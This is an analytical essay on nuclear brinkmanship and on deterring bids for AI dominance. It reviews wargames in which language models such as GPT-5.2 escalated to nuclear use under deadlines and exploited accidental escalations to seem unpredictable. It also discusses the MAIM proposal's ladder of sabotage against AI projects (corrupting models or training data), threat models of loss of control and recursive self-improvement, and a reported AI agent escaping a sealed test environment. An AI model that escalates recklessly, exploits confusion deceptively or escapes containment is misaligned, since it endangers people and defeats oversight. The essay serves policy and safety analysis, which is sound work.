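GPT-5.2 changed the most. In one game, two states competed for the last deposits of minerals that would decide who led the world in technology. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won.

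The critical risk helps to explain this. A player who is losing but sees a 30% chance of recovering later has a critical risk of 70%, because holding back preserves that chance. On the last turn, holding back means certain defeat, so the critical risk rises to 100% even if the player's appetite for risk has not changed.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. One scenario with a deadline told leaders that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would be annihilated. Another said that defeat would destroy their government and that they had to consider all options. Either story might lead a leader to escalate even without a deadline.

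### A game in which disaster costs no more than defeat

In Schelling's theory, a shared danger deters because the disaster is worse than giving way. The rules of Payne's game removed most of that difference, because a side lost if it gave up too much territory or if it suffered a crushing nuclear attack. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn, which never happened. For a player who cared only about winning, disaster was therefore no worse than defeat, and no threat could deter such a player once giving way meant certain defeat.

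The scoring did not penalise destruction, but descriptions of it apparently influenced the models' choices. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never did so. GPT-5.2 stopped short of choosing all-out nuclear war even when it was losing at a deadline, and in one such game it wrote that its strikes should avoid population centres.

A model has no life, family or country to lose, so crisis games played by models are a poor test of whether fear of catastrophe restrains a ruler. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) quotes a commentator named Zhao, who suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as humans perceive them.

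*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) supports the suspicion that the rules mattered. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players. They let the players set their own goals and describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

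League and Dawson's study is the closest to a replication of Payne's among the work published in 2026, but they ran each version only a few times. They also cannot tell whether their results differed from Payne's because of the goals or because of the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

### Accidents and the risk-tolerant leader

Payne's games include two of the main elements of this subject, a danger that leaders do not fully control and a leader who tolerates risk. His results don't show the separate effect of either, because he reports no games without accidents and none in which Beta's leader was cautious.

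Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make a move more aggressive and that Payne's totals include the resulting moves. The objection is fair, although both of GPT-5.2's original choices were extreme.

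No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, although each was prompted to consider doing so. Some tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. The rivals treated accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to attribute other people's actions to their character rather than their circumstances, but the rivals had little reason to think otherwise, since they were never told about the accidents.

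A target that saw an accident usually learned only that its enemy seemed more aggressive. The accidents were therefore more like the hidden nuclear torpedoes around Cuba than Schelling's rocking boat, where both sides can see the risk they share.

Alpha and Beta differed in their leaders' attitudes to risk, but also in their armies, arsenals and nuclear doctrines, and Alpha was the aggressor in every game. Alpha suffered 34 of the 46 accidents, which Payne attributes to its taking nuclear steps more often. The state with the more cautious leader thus seems to have behaved more dangerously, perhaps because it was the aggressor or had more warheads. Payne argues that each model kept its own style whichever state it led, which suggests that the leader's profile had limited influence.

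One game offers weak evidence that a reputation for accepting risk can deter. GPT-5.2 played both sides of a crisis over alliances and, as Alpha, gave Beta's high tolerance for risk as one reason not to respond with force. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and Alpha slowly lost ground, which is what Powell's model predicts for a state that faces a more resolute opponent. But Alpha had learned about Beta's tolerance for risk from its briefing, not from anything Beta did, so the game does not show how a state making threats would identify a risk-tolerant leader.

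### Few games and older models

With 21 games, Payne can show that certain behaviour occurs but not how common it is. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is one of the stronger patterns. All six of its wins came in the eight games with deadlines, which would happen only about 3% of the time if deadlines made no difference. But its opponents and scenarios also differed between the games with and without deadlines.

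Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested, and may behave differently. In an informal test for *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians, to save 1,000 civilians on their own side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never attacked in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but attacked in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same family, did not show this pattern.

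A much larger study suggests that the format of the test also matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 crisis scenarios with five possible answers each. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Each question was separate, with no opponent and nothing to win. Part of the contrast with Payne's 95% comes from counting single answers instead of whole games. Even a 2% chance per move would lead to nuclear use in almost half of games with 31 moves.

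### Comparisons with people

None of these results shows how a human leader would have acted in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to changes in the scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last weakness would be serious for anyone who wanted a model to play a particular kind of risk-acceptant ruler.

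*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including tensions over Taiwan and the Arctic but no nuclear crisis. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, but only between 16% and 33% in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. Models that resemble people at the start of a crisis may therefore stop doing so as it develops, which is when brinkmanship matters most.

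In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports closer agreement between language models and human players. He ran hundreds of simulated wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. A side usually used nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war rather than when its survival was at stake, and usually in a limited way. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but he had given the model material from earlier wargames, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

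Even a model that imitated strategists perfectly might not behave as rulers do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that models are trained on a literature full of threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. If a model were trained only on what governments said publicly in 1962, its data would include Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, but not Kennedy's secret agreement to remove American ones from Turkey. Panda and Reddie conclude that these games teach us about models and not about human leaders.

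The games can still suggest hypotheses about people. Payne's results raise the possibility that a leader who gives way early in a crisis will not do so at a deadline, and that an opponent making threats will mistake the leader's earlier restraint for weakness. Claude made this mistake when it was close to winning a game against GPT-5.2, and lost. Historical evidence and experiments with people are needed to find out whether human leaders do the same.

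### Rulers who take advice from AI

A language model's tendencies matter to a ruler who consults it, even if they are nothing like a human's. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that models already help shape human strategists' discussions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) expresses doubt that political leaders would follow a model's advice against their own judgement.

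A model can do harm even if leaders do not defer to it. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could reinforce leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information. Payne's games suggest that an AI adviser that treats every accident as deliberate could turn a risk meant to encourage restraint into a reason to attack. They also suggest that an adviser that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may give very different advice when time is running out.

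The advice may also vary from one request to the next. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and for 24% of the crisis questions a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers but not in others. A ruler who already wants to take the risk could keep asking until it is recommended. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time, and its answers are independent, he has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five attempts.

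These studies measure what models recommend, not whether their advice changes a leader's decision. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give some human players AI advisers and compare their choices with those of similar players who had none. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that governments should not use a wargame with language models to guide policy or respond to a crisis until it has an auditable case for its safety.

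## Proposals to deter a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states could stop one another from using AI to dominate the world by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. It called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

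They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", for instance by finding its enemies' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they disagree about how it would end.

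"Superintelligence Strategy" seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper imagines 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The paper argues that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

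"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out a ladder of responses that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt a model or its training data, or make chips fail more often than usual. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks on data centres. At the top of the ladder, a state attacks or threatens things unrelated to AI. The paper argues that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

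They also claim that this regime already exists by default, because spying on AI companies and disrupting their work are fairly easy, while protecting a large data centre is hard. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project. On this view, states need only a shared understanding of their position, not a treaty.

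In *Refining MAIM* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked why states had not already gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja concede in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clear, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument gives reason to think MAIM may come to exist, but not that it already does.

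### Sabotage that needs no fear

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation, because a state sabotages the project when it sees an imminent threat. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage is a form of denial, and it can work even on a leader who will accept any risk, since a wrecked data centre cannot train a model.

Denial can also deter, if the leader decides that a doomed project is not worth starting. To see how effective the sabotage must be, take the earlier scale on which catastrophe scores 0, dominance 1 and the status quo 0.5, and suppose that a failed project would leave the bidder with 0.45. Leave out the risks of war and loss of control for now. If p is the chance that the project succeeds despite the sabotage, a risk-neutral bidder goes ahead when

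p + 0.45(1 − p) > 0.5.

He therefore goes ahead if p is above about 9%. The threshold is about 11% for the cautious leader and 6% for the risk-seeking one described earlier. Their critical risks of catastrophe were much further apart, at 29% and 75%, so a threatener who relies on denial doesn't need to know the target's attitude to risk as precisely.

But all three figures are low, so the sabotage has to work about nine times in ten. It has to be this reliable because the bidder loses so little by failing. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND made a similar objection to MAIM, arguing that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. If the two losses were equal, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

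MIRI's researchers doubt that sabotage could be so effective. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier version of a corrupted model. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the wargames the researchers describe, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but the projects continued at a slower pace.

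A delay might still prevent dominance. A state with a six-month lead would lose it if sabotage held it back for a year while its rival kept working. In the wargames, however, both sides sabotaged each other, so neither necessarily fell behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races at all costs. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst sabotage for the most dangerous ones. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would know what they were facing. They do not think any state would continue in the face of such a response.

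A penalty for a failed attempt would make denial more effective. If economic sanctions left the unsuccessful bidder with 0.3 instead of 0.45, the risk-neutral leader would need a 29% chance of success before he went ahead, so sabotage would have to work only about seven times in ten to deter him. Such sanctions add no risk of catastrophe, provided the target does not treat them as an act of war.

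Higher on the ladder, MAIM depends more on punishment and chance. An attack on a power station could start a war that neither government wanted, the kind of danger Schelling described. Partial denial lowers the risk of war that a threat needs to deter. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project, the risk-neutral leader's critical risk of war falls from 50% to about 31%.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave as little to chance as possible. They recommend agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, keeping data centres away from cities and improving cyberattacks so that missiles are not needed. These measures make sense if denial works. If it does not, the remaining threat is that sabotage could turn into war, and the measures weaken that threat by making war less likely.

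### Three dangers that both sides share

A leader who bids for AI dominance could face a shared disaster from his own AI, from a war over sabotage, or from a rival that responds by racing carelessly. The table shows when his decision affects each danger and whether he is likely to fear it.

| Source of danger | Does it depend on the target's decision? | Would a leader set on dominance fear it? |
|---|---|---|
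| His AI escapes control | Only if nobody else would build an equally dangerous system | He may have accepted this risk already, or may not believe in it |
| Sabotage grows into war | Yes, if rivals attack only when he continues | Probably, unless he thinks they are bluffing or expects to win first |
| The threatener races carelessly | Only if the threatener would otherwise have held back | Perhaps, but it also gives him a reason to hurry |

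The danger from his own AI exists before anyone threatens him. As in Tan's race model, it gives him no reason to stop if he expects a rival to build the same thing. Sabotage could make this danger worse. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that corrupting the data that reaches a superintelligent system could disable its safeguards and accidentally unleash it. The essay is about systems connected to nuclear forces, but the same might happen to an AI project that a rival sabotages. Covert sabotage would be a particularly bad threat, because the target would not know about the added risk and everyone would be exposed to it.

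A war over sabotage is closest to Schelling's rocking boat, since the target could avoid it by stopping its AI project. Even a leader who dismisses runaway AI knows what a nuclear war would do, but he may also find it absurd that a rival would start one over a computer program. A leader who expects superintelligence to make him invulnerable has a different reason to ignore the threat. He has to survive only until the project is finished, so he might respond by working faster.

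The third danger is that states that fear falling behind may neglect safety. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States. Suppose that two projects each have an independent 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%. The target's decision to race adds all 36 percentage points if the rival races only in response, but 16 if the rival would race anyway.

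A threatener could try to use this danger by promising to race if the target races and to stop if the target stops. But a large AI project is hard to start and stop on demand, and a target that sees one under way may not believe that it is only a response. If the target also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the rival's carelessness gives it a reason to finish first. This makes the danger the most likely of the three to backfire.

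### Would the United States back down?

Much of the argument about MAIM depends on what a leading state would do after its rival began to attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States is ahead and China tries to stop it. He breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
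|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China therefore delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. Delaney is unsure of the first premise partly because nuclear weapons might still protect China from a more advanced opponent. He notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to catch up quickly, or fear American retaliation too much to attack.

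On the last premise, Delaney thinks most Americans would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. The two governments could agree to a joint slowdown, which China would probably accept if it feared superintelligence enough to attack. American leaders could avoid looking weak by saying they had slowed down because of their own safety concerns.

The United States might instead move its projects underground or spread them over many sites. It might think China was bluffing, since China has often issued "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney also considers the possibility that leaders who favour confrontation would prevail, or that the prize would seem worth the risk of war.

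His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That need not mean world war, but it is the situation in which MAIM would be most dangerous. If a leader who readily accepts risk had only a 20% chance of backing down, the chance of MAIM working would fall to about 8% and the chance of an attack followed by defiance would rise to about 34%, assuming China would attack as readily as before. Delaney points out that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response, so a reputation for recklessness could protect the project.

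The threatener may have a high tolerance for risk too. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it has less hope of competing with them. The most extreme attack he considers is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could destroy electronics across much of the country. Hendrycks and Khoja also think states with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

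### Finding a line that both sides can see

A threat works only if the target knows what will trigger it and the threatener can tell when that has happened. MIRI's researchers list seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the "red line" that triggers the threat. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it. The other four conditions are that the threatener has the means to act, that it has the will, that the threatened cost outweighs the gain, and that the target responds to costs and benefits.

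MIRI's researchers think the red line is MAIM's main weakness. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow with no obvious point at which it takes over the rest. A state could therefore approach fully automated AI research in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow them. MIRI's researchers call this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

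Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems doing research with no human help is a clear enough red line. They say most forecasts allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

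That example works best with a cautious opponent. A bidder who thinks his next step has only an even chance of crossing the line expects half the danger he would if he were sure it would cross. An overconfident bidder may take the vagueness as a sign that nobody will act.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold examines how well states could observe a rival's AI progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm might matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a powerful model that cost relatively little to develop. Progress may also come in sudden bursts at many laboratories. Spies sent to monitor a rival can steal its methods, so their presence looks like an attempt to compete.

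The Modern War Institute essay contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. No similar method could detect the arrival of superintelligence. Even with the physical evidence in 1949, some senior American officials did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

A threatener with imperfect information could attack the wrong project. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to start a recursion, and that intelligence agencies would recognise 80% of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where there was no attempt. With these invented figures, about 70% of alarms would be false. If a state attacked after every alarm, a rival that held back would still face a 10% chance of attack, so it would have less reason to hold back.

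Arnold fears a spiral like the one Schelling described in 1958. A government that thinks its rival is about to mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough has a reason to strike first, even if neither side is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come from racing to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that rivals would be suspicious and poorly informed even without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders, inspections and regular talks should make mistakes less likely. The reply is strong if states adopt the whole proposal, but if they adopt only the readiness to attack, they will still be poorly informed and will also have a plan for acting on that poor information.

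MIRI's researchers propose drawing the line earlier, when advanced chips are produced or gathered in large numbers in data centres. Inspectors can see these activities more easily, and there would be more time to respond. However, an earlier line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. It also has an advantage against a leader who accepts danger, because it relies on keeping the necessary equipment from him rather than frightening him at the last moment.

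### Restraint instead of sabotage

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, joined Rehman and Karl Mueller in criticising MAIM before proposing an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI development, and prepare its society for AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered diseases and systems that escape control.

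Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would let one state seize complete control, and a preventive war would make little sense. He also argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would make a first attack part of the system. He and his colleagues had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

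The two plans give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable so that rivals can sabotage any project, while Mazarr wants states to disperse, hide and defend them so that nobody can expect to gain from attacking first. Following Mazarr's advice should calm a leader who is racing because he fears an attack, but it would also make a leader who wants dominance harder to stop.

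His plan depends on gradual progress. If recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, rivals might be unable to keep up, and a promise of restraint would protect the leading state just when they most wanted to stop it.

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could make such a rival feel safer by credibly promising not to engage in "trampling", their term for using AI to destroy another country's independence. A public promise would be easy to break once American power was overwhelming, because no other country could punish the breach. Even sincere leaders might lose office or change their minds. The remedies Patell and Guest explore include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how an AI model behaves, and limiting which officials can use the most powerful systems.

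Hendrycks and Khoja think that no state could trust its rivals in this way. Patell and Guest agree that trust would be very difficult if everyone were certain that the United States would soon gain unlimited power. But a rival is likely to doubt that such power is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival gives each of these an independent 50% chance, it would estimate a 12.5% chance that the United States will destroy it. A promise that halved only the third probability would reduce that estimate to about 6%. If the rival would start a preventive war once its estimate reached 10%, even a partly believable promise could prevent the war.

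Such a promise would help with a leader who bids for dominance because he fears someone else's, but it would do little to change the mind of one who wants to rule.

### What the two governments say

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that some officials would accept a chance of losing control above 10% if the alternative were to fall behind. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrast it with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit. Their prediction is plausible, but it does not show that any such official exists.

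President Trump's public statements mostly express disbelief. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported on 15 September 2026 on his personal campaign against people who warn of AI catastrophe. *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (Earle, 2026) reports that four days later he included the attack on AI in a list of hoaxes, promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, and announced a new body to watch for bad conduct. He then told the United Nations that the United States rejected global regulation of AI and would keep its lead over China, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026).

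A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax has not knowingly accepted it, and better evidence might change his mind. He may also be exaggerating for political reasons, as Khrushchev and Mao did when they spoke about nuclear war.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called global technological dominance a national security imperative. It also proposed research into understanding and controlling AI, and government testing of advanced models for national security risks. The dominance the plan describes is leadership in technology and markets, which is much less than the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but a foreign government could easily miss the difference.

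Vice President JD Vance has given a different reason for continuing. In a May 2025 *New York Times* interview, he was unsure whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous, because China might not pause and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. He thought a rival's victory might be worse than the danger, which he neither dismissed nor welcomed. Proof that China had stopped too would be the most useful response to a leader with this view.

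Chinese leaders have spoken more openly about the risk. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought risks never encountered before and had to remain safe and controllable. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for international cooperation on safety, and an official safety framework published that September listed loss of control as a danger. Another plan, issued in August, focused on spreading AI through the economy.

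These documents do not show how much risk China would run in a crisis. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China find that experts there expect gradual competition rather than sudden strategic defeat, and think using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. That could change if they became convinced that superintelligence was near. Delaney's point about Chinese scepticism suggests the same thing, since a government that does not believe in the prize has no reason yet to reveal what it would risk to win it.

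### What the heads of AI companies say

Some company leaders believe that superintelligence could bring dominance and that it could also escape control. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues divide expert opinion into three groups, while acknowledging that many experts fall between them. The first group expects superintelligence to give its owners dominance, the second expects it to escape control and probably destroy humanity, and the third expects AI to replace many workers but transform the world less completely. Here, a leader counts as accepting danger if he takes the possibility of losing control seriously and builds the system anyway.

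Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to stating such a risk in numbers. Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10% to 25%, including deliberate misuse, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it at 0%. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". These estimates cover the effects of AI built by anyone, so we cannot infer from them how much of the risk he thinks Anthropic adds, and he may believe the company reduces it.

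His speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 suggests that he does. ABC News quotes him as saying that AI could be a risk to humanity, and that Anthropic believes it has "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks. Someone who believes this can continue without welcoming risk, because stopping would leave the work to less careful people. As in the race models, a warning that AI is more dangerous could make him more eager to stay ahead.

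Amodei had also called for a slower pace. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance* (2026), he published an essay in mid-September called "We Must Pace the Frontier", warning that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly endorsed his call.

Musk made the remark that sounds most like indifference to disaster at the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025. He said that AI far smarter than humans would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. If he meant this literally, he sees some value in witnessing superintelligence even if it ends badly, which would make a shared disaster less frightening to him. But the comment was casual,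 and in 2026 he supported a slowdown, which suggests that he is not indifferent.

Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Taken literally, this would mean a critical risk of zero and an end to any project that might go disastrously wrong. He more likely meant that companies should keep reducing the risk. At the same meeting, he denied that OpenAI was trapped in a race and said it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after their leaders first called for a slower pace. The releases do not prove that either man was insincere, since both had promised to delay only models they found dangerous.

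### A limit on superintelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a way to turn such promises into a rule. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

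One proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This rules out the most extreme kind of leader, who thinks going without superintelligence is as bad as disaster. But the statement compares two certain outcomes, so even someone eager to take risks could agree with it. The proposal does not specify what chance of losing control OpenAI's leaders would accept.

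OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might need something like global surveillance. The new proposal is more open to limits, but only if the whole industry accepts them.

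OpenAI's conduct is somewhat better evidence than its statements. OpenAI reports that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, because an AI agent had broken out of a sealed test environment, and that this cost it ground against competitors. If so, it was willing to give up some of its lead when it saw a specific danger. A temporary pause after an accident is still a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence while a rival continues.

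Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. This would suit leaders who are racing mainly because others are. Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals will not accept voluntary limits unless someone can detect and stop violations, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to begin. The US government could enforce such limits on American companies by law, without sabotage. It would first have to decide that the danger was real, and China would have to accept a similar check on its own companies.
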